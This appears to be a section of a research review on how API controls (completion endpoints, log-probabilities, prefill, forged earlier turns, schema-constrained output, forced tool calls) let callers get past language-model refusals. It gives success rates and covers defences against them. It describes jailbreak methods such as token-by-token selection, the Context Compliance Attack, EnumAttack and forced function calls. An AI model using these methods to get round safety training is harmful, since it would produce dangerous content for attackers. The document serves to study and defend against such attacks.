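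This is a minor secret that gives an attacker no obvious help with a jailbreak, but a customer might use it to notice that a provider has switched to a cheaper format. The method requires the list of most likely tokens, and a developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that requests for that list fail on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models.

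## Raw completion endpoints

OpenAI opened its first API for language models in June 2020 without a chat format. The caller sent text and the model continued it. The endpoint can also return the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's reference page, *Completions*.

A raw completion endpoint lets the caller do several things that usually require the weights. The caller writes all the text before the first generated token, including any speaker's words, and can end that text partway through the assistant's reply. So a company that offers raw completion also offers prefill, even if it doesn't intend to. The caller can also use logit bias to force a single token, then continue without the bias.

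### What missing chat markers do

The caller can also leave out the chat template. Refusal training uses text that contains the template's markers, so a chat model may refuse less reliably without them.

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), a study of eight open-source models, found that adding one space to the end of the template could be enough to get past refusals. The space is technically a one-character prefill, but it contains no agreement to the request, so refusals seem to depend partly on the template exactly matching the one used in training. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Leong, Yin and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms tend to be anchored in the template region.

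Leaving out the markers also has a drawback for the attacker, because it can make a chat model's answers worse, as Google warned for Gemma.

### Base, instruction-tuned and chat models

How much a completion endpoint weakens a model's safeguards depends on how the company trained the model and how much of the prompt format the API enforces.

| Model | Refusal training | Chat markers | Caller can start the answer | Log-probabilities |
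|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 and babbage-002 | Little or none | None | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Some | None | Yes | Yes |
| Claude through Text Completions | That of a chat model | The caller writes them, and the API checks them | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0301) on Azure | That of a chat model | The caller writes them | Apparently | No |

OpenAI described davinci-002 and babbage-002 as base models. A developer in the forum thread *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?* warns that they never learned to produce an end-of-output token, so they keep generating text until they reach the caller's limit. Models like these rarely refuse requests, as Qi and colleagues' tests of base models showed, so any protection has to come from filters, account monitoring or the model's own lack of ability.

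OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, much as it did the older text-davinci-003. OpenAI's model page, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, compares the model's capabilities with those of GPT-3 models and says that it works only with the completion endpoint. The model presumably learned any refusals from text without chat markers, in which case an attacker gains nothing by leaving the markers out. The attacker can still write the start of the model's answer.

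Anthropic's Text Completions API served chat models. The caller wrote the whole conversation as one string, with a plain-text label before each turn. Anthropic's *Legacy API* explains that the endpoint returned an error unless the first turn was the human's and the last was the assistant's, so a caller couldn't drop the labels and have Claude continue arbitrary text.

Users of the newer Messages API could still write the start of Claude's reply. Anthropic's migration guide has a section called "Putting words in Claude's mouth", which prefills the beginning of a greeting in the old format and then shows how to get the same result in the new one. Moving to the Messages API therefore took very little away from an attacker, and the prefill attacks of 2024 didn't need the older endpoint.

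The older API also removed a trailing space after the last assistant label. Anthropic presented this as tidying up badly formatted prompts, but it happened to block the one-space trick that worked on open models.

Microsoft's Azure service briefly offered rawer access to an OpenAI chat model than OpenAI's own chat API does. *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* explains how to send text to version 0301 of GPT-3.5 Turbo through the completion endpoint, with the caller typing the special tokens that mark each message. Microsoft advised developers to check that their prompts were well formed, which suggests that the endpoint didn't enforce the format itself. If so, a caller could have ended the prompt partway through an assistant message and had the model continue it, a kind of prefill that OpenAI's chat API doesn't allow. The endpoint returned an error when a caller requested log-probabilities.

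This was a preview feature for a single version of the model, which Microsoft planned to retire as early as August 2024. GPT-4 was available only through the chat endpoint.

### Choosing among the model's less likely tokens

A completion endpoint that returns log-probabilities lets the caller take over the sampling step. Suppose the text so far is "The shop's mascot is a", and the API lists "cat" at 60%, "dog" at 30% and "newt" at 1%. The caller can add "newt", send the text back, and get a continuation about a newt. Ordinary sampling would pick "newt" about once in 100 tries. An answer that depended on three choices this unlikely would come up about once in a million tries. A caller who tried five listed tokens at each of the three points, keeping the best one each time, would need 15 continuations.

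Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs*, used this to get around refusals. They sent each harmful request in plain words. When the model refused, their software had it write a sentence starting with each of the most likely next tokens, and a separate language model picked the sentence that best fitted the request. The model then continued from that sentence. If it later began refusing again, the software found where the refusal began, discarded the text from that point and repeated the selection.

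The 50 requests came from a 2023 red-teaming competition and ranged from illegal weapons to persuading people to feed chocolate to their dogs. Two automatic classifiers screened the answers, and at least two of the researchers then checked each one for relevance, completeness and clarity. These manual checks make the success rates more trustworthy than most.

The paper's main result, a 92% success rate on the first attempt, is an average over five open-weight models. On those models, the software could choose among the 1,000 most likely tokens. OpenAI's API listed only the top five, so the researchers also tested Llama-2-70B with the same limit for comparison.

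| Model, choosing among five tokens | Success rate | Success rate with an agreement prefilled | Average interventions without the prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 76% | 76% | 4.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914 | 76% | 76% | 4.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 46% | 92% | 14.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8% | 66% | 2.4 |

The first two rows are probably the same model, since one is a dated snapshot of the other and the results are almost identical. That leaves two production models. The attack needed few queries on both GPT-3.5 entries, averaging 33 to 36. It's hard to tell how much of the 76% the attack caused without a success rate for the same requests without intervention. But four or more interventions per answer suggest that the model often began to refuse.

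On Llama, the attack succeeded on the first attempt for 94% of requests when the list of probabilities covered 1,000 tokens, and for 8% when it covered only five. Prefilling an agreement raised the five-token rate to 66%. Limiting log-probabilities can therefore be a strong defence against this attack, but it is much weaker if the caller can also write the opening of the answer.

Prefilling an agreement also doubled the success rate on text-davinci-003, from 46% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the initial rate reflected the model's limited capacity and knowledge of harmful topics. The increase counts against that explanation, because the model could evidently produce good answers to nearly all the requests once its response began with an agreement.

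A caller could probably have got around the limit of five as well. Until March 2024, using logit bias to ban the five listed tokens would have brought the next five onto the list. Repeating this would have revealed up to about 300 candidates per position.

The attack also gives some evidence about how far into an answer a model can still refuse. On Llama-2-70B, with the long list of tokens, choosing only the first token of the answer succeeded on 26 of the 50 requests, compared with 47 when the software could also intervene later. The open-weight models typically wrote 74 to 90 tokens of harmful text between interventions. These results fit the finding that a supplied opening weakens refusals, but they also show that these models could return to refusing well into an answer.

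This attack requires an API that provides both a list of likely tokens and a way to resume from a chosen one. OpenAI's completion models offered both, but its chat API eventually offered only the list. Anthropic's APIs, and apparently Azure's endpoint for GPT-3.5 Turbo, offered only the way to resume. The attack could therefore never be run directly on the main Claude and GPT chat models, so the 92% figure does not measure how vulnerable they were.

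### OpenAI's move to chat

OpenAI had decided to move away from completion models five months before that paper appeared. In July 2023, it opened GPT-4 to all paying API customers, labelled the Completions API "legacy", and said it had no plans to release new public models on it. It scheduled older completion models, including text-davinci-003, to shut down on January 4, 2024, and offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 as replacements.

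Its reasons included that structured prompts often produced better results, that the chat API already accounted for 97% of GPT use through the API, and that retiring old models would free up computing capacity. The one security reason was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text from an outsider. Separating an app's instructions from its users' messages makes that harder.

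If a business pastes customers' messages into a single string, a customer can type a marker that starts a new turn, which is why Microsoft told developers to stop their users from entering special tokens. This threat differs from most of the attacks described so far, in which the attacker uses their own API account and already controls the messages of every role.

OpenAI acknowledged that developers would miss log-probabilities, which the chat API didn't yet return, and said it was working on them.

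### The limit on echoed prompts

In 2023, OpenAI also limited a completion setting called echo, which returned the caller's prompt along with the model's continuation. When the caller also requested log-probabilities, the response showed the probability the model assigned to each token of the prompt. A developer could use this to compare two wordings of a question, or to score several fixed answers without generating them.

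An attacker could use the same setting to run a search with far fewer requests. GCG minimises a loss that adds up one log-probability for each token in a target opening. With echo, a caller could put the request and the opening into a single prompt and read all the log-probabilities at once. Without echo, scoring a 20-token opening would take about 20 requests, each ending one token later than the last. This would work only if the API listed the right token every time or the caller used logit bias to add it.

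Developers complained about the short notice. They guessed that OpenAI wanted to stop people from measuring how well its models knew copyrighted texts, or to discourage tools that use probabilities to detect AI-written homework. The idea that OpenAI was trying to stop jailbreak searches is also a guess.

### The shutdown in September 2026

On September 26, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 on September 28, 2026. It said that use of the models was declining and that removing them would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, but it did not mention any attack. Microsoft's *legacy models* gives an earlier retirement date, January 27, 2025, for babbage-002 and davinci-002 on Azure.

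The shutdown appears to have gone ahead, though the confirmation is indirect. OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements leaves out models that are already retired, and by November 2026 it no longer included any of the three. The earliest date on the list was December 1. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, and says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that.

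Customers' fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 were to remain available until October 23, 2026. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one customer objected that many people had spent a lot of time adapting such models to their needs.

The same October list included names such as "gpt-4-completions" and "gpt-3.5-turbo-completions", which suggest that OpenAI had set up some chat models to work with the completion endpoint. That wouldn't contradict its 2023 statement, which covered only public releases. The names alone don't show who could use these versions or whether they accepted text without chat markers.

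### What remains

No leading closed model appears to have a public raw completion endpoint in late 2026. Anthropic still documents its text completion endpoint, but that endpoint was never fully raw. Anthropic's *Create a Text Completion* marks it as deprecated and says that future models won't be compatible with it. The page lists recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as possible values for the model setting, but this is poor evidence that they work there, because the list looks like one shared across Anthropic's whole API and the page's example uses Claude 2.1.

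xAI, which makes the Grok models, may still have something similar. A July 2026 listing by API Evangelist, which catalogues APIs, includes a legacy xAI endpoint for text completion that is compatible with Anthropic's API and doesn't support reasoning models. xAI's *API Reference* still had a section for legacy and deprecated endpoints in September 2026. If the text endpoint survives, the restriction on reasoning models probably keeps it away from xAI's strongest ones.

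## Forged earlier turns, fixed output formats and forced tool calls

A caller who can't prefill the start of a model's answer can still invent the model's earlier replies, require the new one to follow a fixed format, or force the model to call a particular tool. Only a fixed format can do everything prefill did, because a strict enough format sets the exact words the answer begins with.

| Control | What the caller fixes | What the model still chooses | Does Claude Opus 5.5 accept it? |
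|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | The first words of the answer | Everything after them | No |
| Forged turn | The earlier conversation | The whole answer, including its first word | Yes |
| Structured output | The format and, in some schemas, exact words | The text in any open fields | Yes |
| Forced tool call | Which tool the model calls | What it sends to the tool | No |

### Inventing the model's earlier replies

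Many chat APIs keep no record of a conversation, so the caller's program sends the whole history with each request, and the model works from whatever it receives. Suppose a customer asks the clothes shop's assistant about jumpers. The program would normally include the assistant's real reply in the next request, but it could replace that reply with an invented one in which the assistant recommended a wool jumper and offered to explain how to wash it. If the next user message is "yes", the model will probably explain how to wash wool.

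Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, turned this into a jailbreak called the Context Compliance Attack. In the invented reply, the assistant discusses a sensitive subject and offers to give restricted details. The attacker then accepts the offer in the next user message. The attack needs no search, log-probabilities or second model.

They ran 11 tasks on each model, with five tries per task, and counted a task as a success if any try produced the restricted content. They checked all the answers by hand.

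| Model | Successful tasks out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 11 |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 8 |
| o1 | 6 |
| Llama 2 (7B and 70B) | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave in on most of the tasks, though it held out against writing an explicit sexual scene.

These counts mix serious requests with mild ones. Two of the tasks were a sweary rant about inflation and a description of a fight, which some models would write if simply asked. The paper gives no results for the same tasks without the forged history. The mix matters most for o1, because the attack failed on all four requests for ransomware or for instructions to make a drug, a poison or a bomb. It worked on GPT-4.5 for three of those four.

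Unlike a prefill, a forged turn leaves the model to start a new message, which it can still open with a refusal. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a five-token prefill often got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, but in the other study the forged conversation never worked on that model. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different requests.

Anthropic calls a forged turn a full-turn prefill. It describes partial-turn prefills, in which the model has to finish an incomplete message, as "more powerful". The public API blocks partial-turn prefills for Claude Opus 4.6, so the automated audit of that model scored only its susceptibility to forged turns. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 resisted them slightly better than Opus 4.5 did. Like the audit's earlier prefill scores, this result isn't an attack success rate.

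Anthropic was still testing Opus 4.8 with forged turns in May 2026. A month later, it reported a small regression in prefill susceptibility for Sonnet 5. That result probably concerns forged turns too, since the audits of both Opus models had excluded partial-turn prefill from the prefill susceptibility score.

### Storing or signing the history

Russinovich and Salem propose that providers either store conversations themselves or sign them. To sign a conversation, the provider uses a secret key to compute a code from the text and sends it with the reply. If the caller later changes a word, the code no longer matches. Russinovich and Salem consider signing more scalable, because storing every user's chats would be expensive. Neither measure would help with an open-weight model unless its developer built the check into the model.

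*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) tested a similar check, in which the software around a model stored a hash (a short fingerprint) of the history after each turn. If the history had changed by the next turn, the software restored the last clean copy. This caught every rewritten history, and the model never accepted the false claims planted there. The check gave no protection against attacks in the current message, which left the history unchanged. The test was small, with ten injected turns per condition, and it measured whether the model accepted false claims rather than whether it gave harmful answers.

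An attacker can exploit the same gap by pasting an invented conversation into a single user message. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compared this with sending the same text as separate turns with proper roles. The single message succeeded 73.5% of the time on average by a looser standard and 29.0% by a stricter one, and the separate turns did much better on every model tested. Signed histories would remove that advantage, but much of the attack's strength comes from its content, which a caller can send in one message without forging earlier turns.

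Signing should help more when the attacker isn't the API customer. Many websites add a chatbot through a plugin, and a visitor's browser may store the conversation history. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) found eight such plugins, used by 8,000 websites, that accepted histories from the browser without checking them. Seven of the eight also let a visitor insert system messages, which a model normally treats as the site owner's instructions. The plugins' dashboards left out the forged messages, so the owner wouldn't see them. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), forged histories made prompt injection three to eight times as successful on plugins like these. The plugin's maker could fix this by keeping the history on its own server, without any change to the model's API.

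### How a schema rules out tokens

Structured output is the modern answer to the problem that the shop solved by prefilling a brace. The caller sends a schema, which is a description of the format the answer has to follow. It might require a JSON record with a colour, chosen from a fixed list, and a size, which must be a number. The software converts this into a set of grammar rules. Before each token, it checks which tokens could come next without breaking the rules and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity:

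$$p'_i = \frac{m_i e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is allowed at this point and 0 if it isn't. In the toy model from the first section, if the rules allow only mup and zan, their probabilities rise from 1.58% and 0.58% to 73.1% and 26.9%. If the rules allow only zan, the model has to produce it.

This works like a logit bias that the software recalculates at every position, so a schema can force a word once and then leave the rest of the output unconstrained.

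A schema can reproduce a prefill. If one field's only permitted value is "Our jumper of the week is" and the next field is open text, the model has to write the fixed words and then continue from them, as if the caller had prefilled them. Unlike a prefill, a schema can also put another fixed field after the open one, so that the caller's words interrupt the model's. It can also block the token that ends the answer until every field is complete, which stops the model from breaking off early, though the model can still refuse inside an open field.

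### Jailbreaks through structured output

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks of this kind. EnumAttack puts the harmful request and an agreement to answer it into schema fields that permit only one value, while the prompt asks for something harmless. DictAttack splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful, and relies on the model to put it back together. The table gives success rates on AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o, with and without a filter that inspects the schema.

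| Model | Plain request | EnumAttack | EnumAttack, filtered | DictAttack | DictAttack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 3.4% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 3.3% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 99.2% | 97.5% |

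The EnumAttack figures are the better evidence that a schema can substitute for prefill. Requests to GPT-4o that almost never worked on their own always worked when the schema forced the wording. But a filter that checks the schema stops nearly all of these attacks, because the schema contains the harmful text in full.

DictAttack depends much more than EnumAttack on the model's ability to solve a puzzle. It succeeded only 24% of the time on Llama-3-8B, which often failed to reassemble the request, while EnumAttack succeeded 84% of the time. The main experiments don't include the same puzzle written entirely in the prompt, so it's hard to say how much the schema contributed. So although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the disguised requests at high rates, the results don't show whether forced wording would have worked on them.

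The researchers also tried a stronger filter, in which GPT-4o read the prompt and the schema together. It detected 24.2% of DictAttack attempts, but only 5.3% when the attacker sent the two halves in separate turns. They calculated the success rates with these filters in place by reducing the unfiltered rate by the share of attempts detected, which is reasonable when the filter and the model work independently.

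A smaller experiment traced how the constraints changed the first few tokens of an answer. Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model from Microsoft, refused a plain harmful request with nearly 100% probability, and telling it to begin by agreeing barely changed that. Requiring JSON output cut the refusal probability by about half, even before the schema forced any particular words. With EnumAttack, direct refusals disappeared, but harmless continuations were still likely. Harmful continuations became the most likely outcome only with an added system prompt.

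Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts producing harmful content, cut EnumAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 84% to 32%. Combining the schema with an optimised jailbreak prompt raised the rate to 78% against the defended model, compared with 6% for the prompt alone.

Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the problem in early 2025, but they can't see what either company has done about it. DictAttack still worked on GPT-5, which came out after that warning, despite any changes OpenAI had made by then. They left Claude out because Anthropic's public API had no comparable schema feature at the time. It has one now, but their results don't show how well Claude resists this kind of attack.

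Inspecting schemas for harmful text won't be enough if a harmless schema can also lead to harmful output. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that ordinary, publicly available grammars for programming languages can lead models to write malicious code. Such a grammar allows only valid programs, so the model can't refuse in plain English. It could still refuse in a code comment, but that would look very different from the stock refusals it learned. Callers can impose full grammars on many open-weight models, while APIs for closed models often limit structured output to JSON schemas.

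### Making the model call a tool

Chat models can also call tools, which are functions in the caller's program. The caller gives the model each function's name, description and list of arguments. If a customer asks whether a jumper is in stock, the model writes a call to the shop's stock function, with the colour and size as arguments. The program runs the function and sends back the result, which the model uses in its reply. Normally the model decides whether to call a function, but many APIs let the caller force it to call one, or to call a particular one.

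In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) forced the model to call a function so that it couldn't refuse in an ordinary message. They described the function as a tool for writing a novel, and its one required argument was a passage containing the harmful material. The function never had to run, because the attacker could read the argument as soon as the model had written it.

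Researchers tested a forced function call attack on six models with 50 AdvBench requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on average with one try per request, and 97% of the time with up to five. They then repeated it on three of the models with the function call optional, and again with the function's text pasted into a normal chat message.

| Model | Forced call | Optional call | Same text in a chat message |
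|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

On GPT-4o, nearly the whole effect comes from forcing the call, since an optional call worked less well than an ordinary message. On Claude and Gemini, the function format helped the attack even when the call was optional. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers had done less safety training on function arguments than on chat replies, which would explain the results on Claude and Gemini but not on GPT-4o.

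Gemini's filters also failed to catch harmful text in function arguments. They blocked none of the requests that used this method, compared with about a third of those in two other jailbreaks the researchers tried.

The attack also worked without the API. Wu and colleagues used a feature open to ordinary users to build a custom version of ChatGPT with the function attached, and it answered all 50 requests.

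Adding a safety reminder to the function's description cut the success rate to 10% on GPT-4 Turbo and to zero on the three models in the table. This shows the models could recognise the problem when prompted to look for it. But the caller writes the description, so the provider would have to add the reminder itself.

A forced call restores only part of the control that prefill gave the caller. It guarantees that the answer will be a function call, much as the prefilled brace guaranteed JSON, but the model still generates the first word of the argument and can start a refusal there. If the API also enforces a strict schema on the arguments, the caller may be able to set some of those words too.

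More recent attacks combine tool calls with forged history. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes one that builds up a series of function calls and fake validator errors to push the model towards the output the attacker wants.

### What Claude Opus 5.5 no longer allows

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model returns an error if a caller tries to force a tool call. Callers can still let the model decide whether to call a tool, or forbid calls. The same limit applies to Claude Fable 5.1. For developers who need output that fits a schema, Anthropic suggests structured outputs, or optional tool calls with a strict schema for the arguments. Anthropic has therefore removed forced tool calls as a substitute for prefill, but it recommends structured outputs, which are potentially a stronger substitute.

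Callers also can't turn off Opus 5.5's thinking, the reasoning it does before it answers. They could on Opus 5, except at the two highest effort settings. Anthropic's page gives no reason for either change, but the two may be connected. A provider can force a tool call by writing the start of the call for the model, which is hard to do when the model always thinks first.

Always-on thinking removes a setting that made jailbreaks easier. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when thinking was off or effort was set to low. Struppek and colleagues had found a much larger effect on GPT-OSS-120B when they left its reasoning empty, but they also prefilled the answer.

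Other current Claude models have looser restrictions on turning thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, callers can still turn it off on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5, and can turn off the thinking before the first tool call on Sonnet 5.5.

### Preserved thinking

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted thinking blocks, which the caller sends back with the next request so that Claude can build on them. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, each block carries a signature showing that Claude produced it. Struppek and colleagues invented reasoning for open-weight models, but the signature should stop a caller from doing the same with Claude.

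The signature on its own didn't protect what came before the block. A caller could get a real thinking block from Claude, rewrite the earlier conversation, and send both back. According to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, callers used edits like this to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. They could then use the reasoning for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic says some distillation operations use thousands of fake accounts.

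The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before a thinking block haven't changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the request fails unless the caller has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. Claude then answers without that earlier reasoning, which can take many more tokens.

| Model | Accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
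| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Checked | Not checked |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them. The rule also covers customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one, so distillers who lose an account can't easily continue its saved conversations in another. This restriction supplements other measures, such as the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 to detect distillation attempts.

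Ordinary programs also edit their histories. Long-running agents often replace old messages with a summary to save space, or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic has had to add features that let developers do these things without failing the check. Signing whole conversations, as Russinovich and Salem propose, would probably break many of the same programs.

Preserved thinking resembles their proposal, but it protects only Claude's reasoning, not the whole conversation. If a history has no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to check. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation, callers can also add a turn from another company's model as plain text, and the API has no obvious way to tell such a turn from one the caller made up. So a caller can still give Claude invented replies, although on Opus 5.5 Claude will always think before responding to them.

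## Defences that leave the controls available

A company that keeps offering prefill has to stop a harmful opening from leading to a harmful answer. It can do this in training and, as a last step, by filtering the answer before the caller sees it. If it keeps offering log-probabilities, it has to limit what callers can learn from them. Most of the tests described below used small open-weight models, and few included an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

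### Training a model to return to a refusal

Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. To protect the later tokens as well, Qi and colleagues made training examples in which an answer starts to help with a harmful request and then abruptly refuses. Each of the 256 examples combined a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce $r$ after the first $k$ tokens of $h$. Half the time $k$ was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They also mixed in harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$, so that it would keep behaving normally elsewhere. The training minimised

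$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_M(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_M(y' \mid x')\right]$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.2, so the harmless examples had four times the weight of the refusals.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the researchers' 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
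| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against text-davinci-003 on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That comparison might not reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The retrained model's results against prefills are excellent, but it was trained for such attacks, and every tested opening was well within the 100-token range used in training. GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, and a caller can run a similar search through an API that returns log-probabilities. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the retrained model's refusals, although they held up better than the original model's when the fine-tuning data was harmless. The researchers didn't test prefills written specifically to defeat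 the retrained model, and they didn't test any closed models.

Later, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also found that deeper training helps. Its staged schedule suppressed harmful tokens well into an answer and made models more resistant to prefills than a standard method did.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer, check the draft for safety, and only then reply. The researchers adapted their attack to this defence by adding text that imitated the start of the model's safety check. They added it to both plain requests and three known kinds of jailbreak. The average safety score fell by only 3.68%, to 0.93 out of 1. The score was lower, at 0.78, against prompts from PAIR, a method in which one model rewrites jailbreaks for use on another.

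The researchers suggest blocking this attack by rejecting user messages that contain the special markers. The imitation text was therefore apparently in the user's message, where it would probably be weaker than a real prefill. The check would miss a prefill written in ordinary words.

### Correcting the model while it runs

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) adjusts the model's activations, rather than its weights, as the model reads a prefill and writes its answer. It uses the Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the model into the words they make more likely. With this tool, it finds directions in the activations associated with refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and with harm words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Each direction's score is zero at the average for harmless conversations and 1 at one standard deviation above it.

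The researchers tracked these scores from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Both scores fell as the prefill grew longer. The refusal score dropped to the level of a harmless conversation, but the harm score stayed above that level. This fits Kwon's finding that a model can comply after a prefill even though it registered the request as harmful.

J-Anchor therefore takes its reading at the marker, before the prefill starts. If neither score is high enough there, it leaves the model alone. If one is, it sets a target for the refusal score:

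$$z^\star = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}})$$

The researchers set $\rho$ to 2 or 3, depending on the model. Suppose the refusal score at the marker is 2.0, the harm score is 1.5, and $\rho$ is 3. The target is 6, three times the larger score. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.2 partway through the prefill, the software adds 5.8. Once the model is writing its own text, the software intervenes only when the score drops below 2.0, and then raises it to 6 again. The real method does this for several refusal directions in many of the model's layers. Yang and colleagues call this restoring the refusal, but the target is two or three times as high as the strongest signal before the attack.

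The tests covered four open-weight models, first with a short agreement as the prefill and then with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer from another model. The table gives attack success rates on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model | Short prefill, without and with J-Anchor | 500-token prefill, without and with | Harmless requests refused, without and with |
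|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

On a second set of harmless requests, refusals by Qwen3.5-4B rose from 11.7% to 17.0%, the largest increase according to the main judge model. According to a second judge model, Gemma's refusals on the same requests rose more, from 3.0% to 11.7%. Scores on two sets of 100 maths problems changed by at most three points, too little to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues don't report how much J-Anchor slows a model down.

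The comparison between J-Anchor and *Any-Depth Alignment* depends heavily on the judge. One version of *Any-Depth Alignment* re-inserts the assistant markers every 25 tokens and uses a probe at those points to decide whether to stop the answer. On Gemma, according to the main judge, this version refused 60.4% of harmless requests and J-Anchor refused 16.0%. According to the second judge, the rates were 12.8% and 15.6%, which reverses the ranking. J-Anchor's attack success rates are low under both judges.

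It's also unclear how much of the effect on Gemma comes from restoring refusals. When the researchers pushed the activations in random directions instead, the short prefill's success rate on Gemma still fell to 0.3%. On the other three models, random directions left it between 34.5% and 49.5%, so the refusal directions clearly mattered there.

An adaptive attacker would probably target the first step. J-Anchor acts only if the original request registers as harmful or already triggers a refusal, and all the requests in this test were plainly worded. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined prefills with a long template that disguised the situation, and a template like that might keep both scores too low to activate J-Anchor. Yang and colleagues didn't test this or try the method on a closed model. But a company could run it on its own servers, where an API caller couldn't disable it.

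### Recognising text the model didn't write

If models could tell when someone else had written part of their answer, they could treat that part with suspicion. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can detect such text. The main test used everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee, because a model might reject a harmful prefill simply for being harmful. For each model, the researchers kept only questions that it answered the same way seven times out of seven. They then inserted text arguing for the other option as unfinished reasoning, as the opening of the answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

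They recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Afterwards, they asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from a prefill attack, and counted a correct yes as detection. Balanced accuracy averages the share of inserted text that the model flags and the share of its own text that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Inserted text | Flagged | Balanced accuracy | Flagged when the text imitates the model |
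|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning | 34% | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Opening of the answer | 35% | 68% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier turn | 9% | 55% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning | 89% | About 94% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Opening of the answer | 66% | 82% | 3% |

The balanced accuracies here are calculated from the detection and false-alarm rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing, so their balanced accuracy was about 50%.

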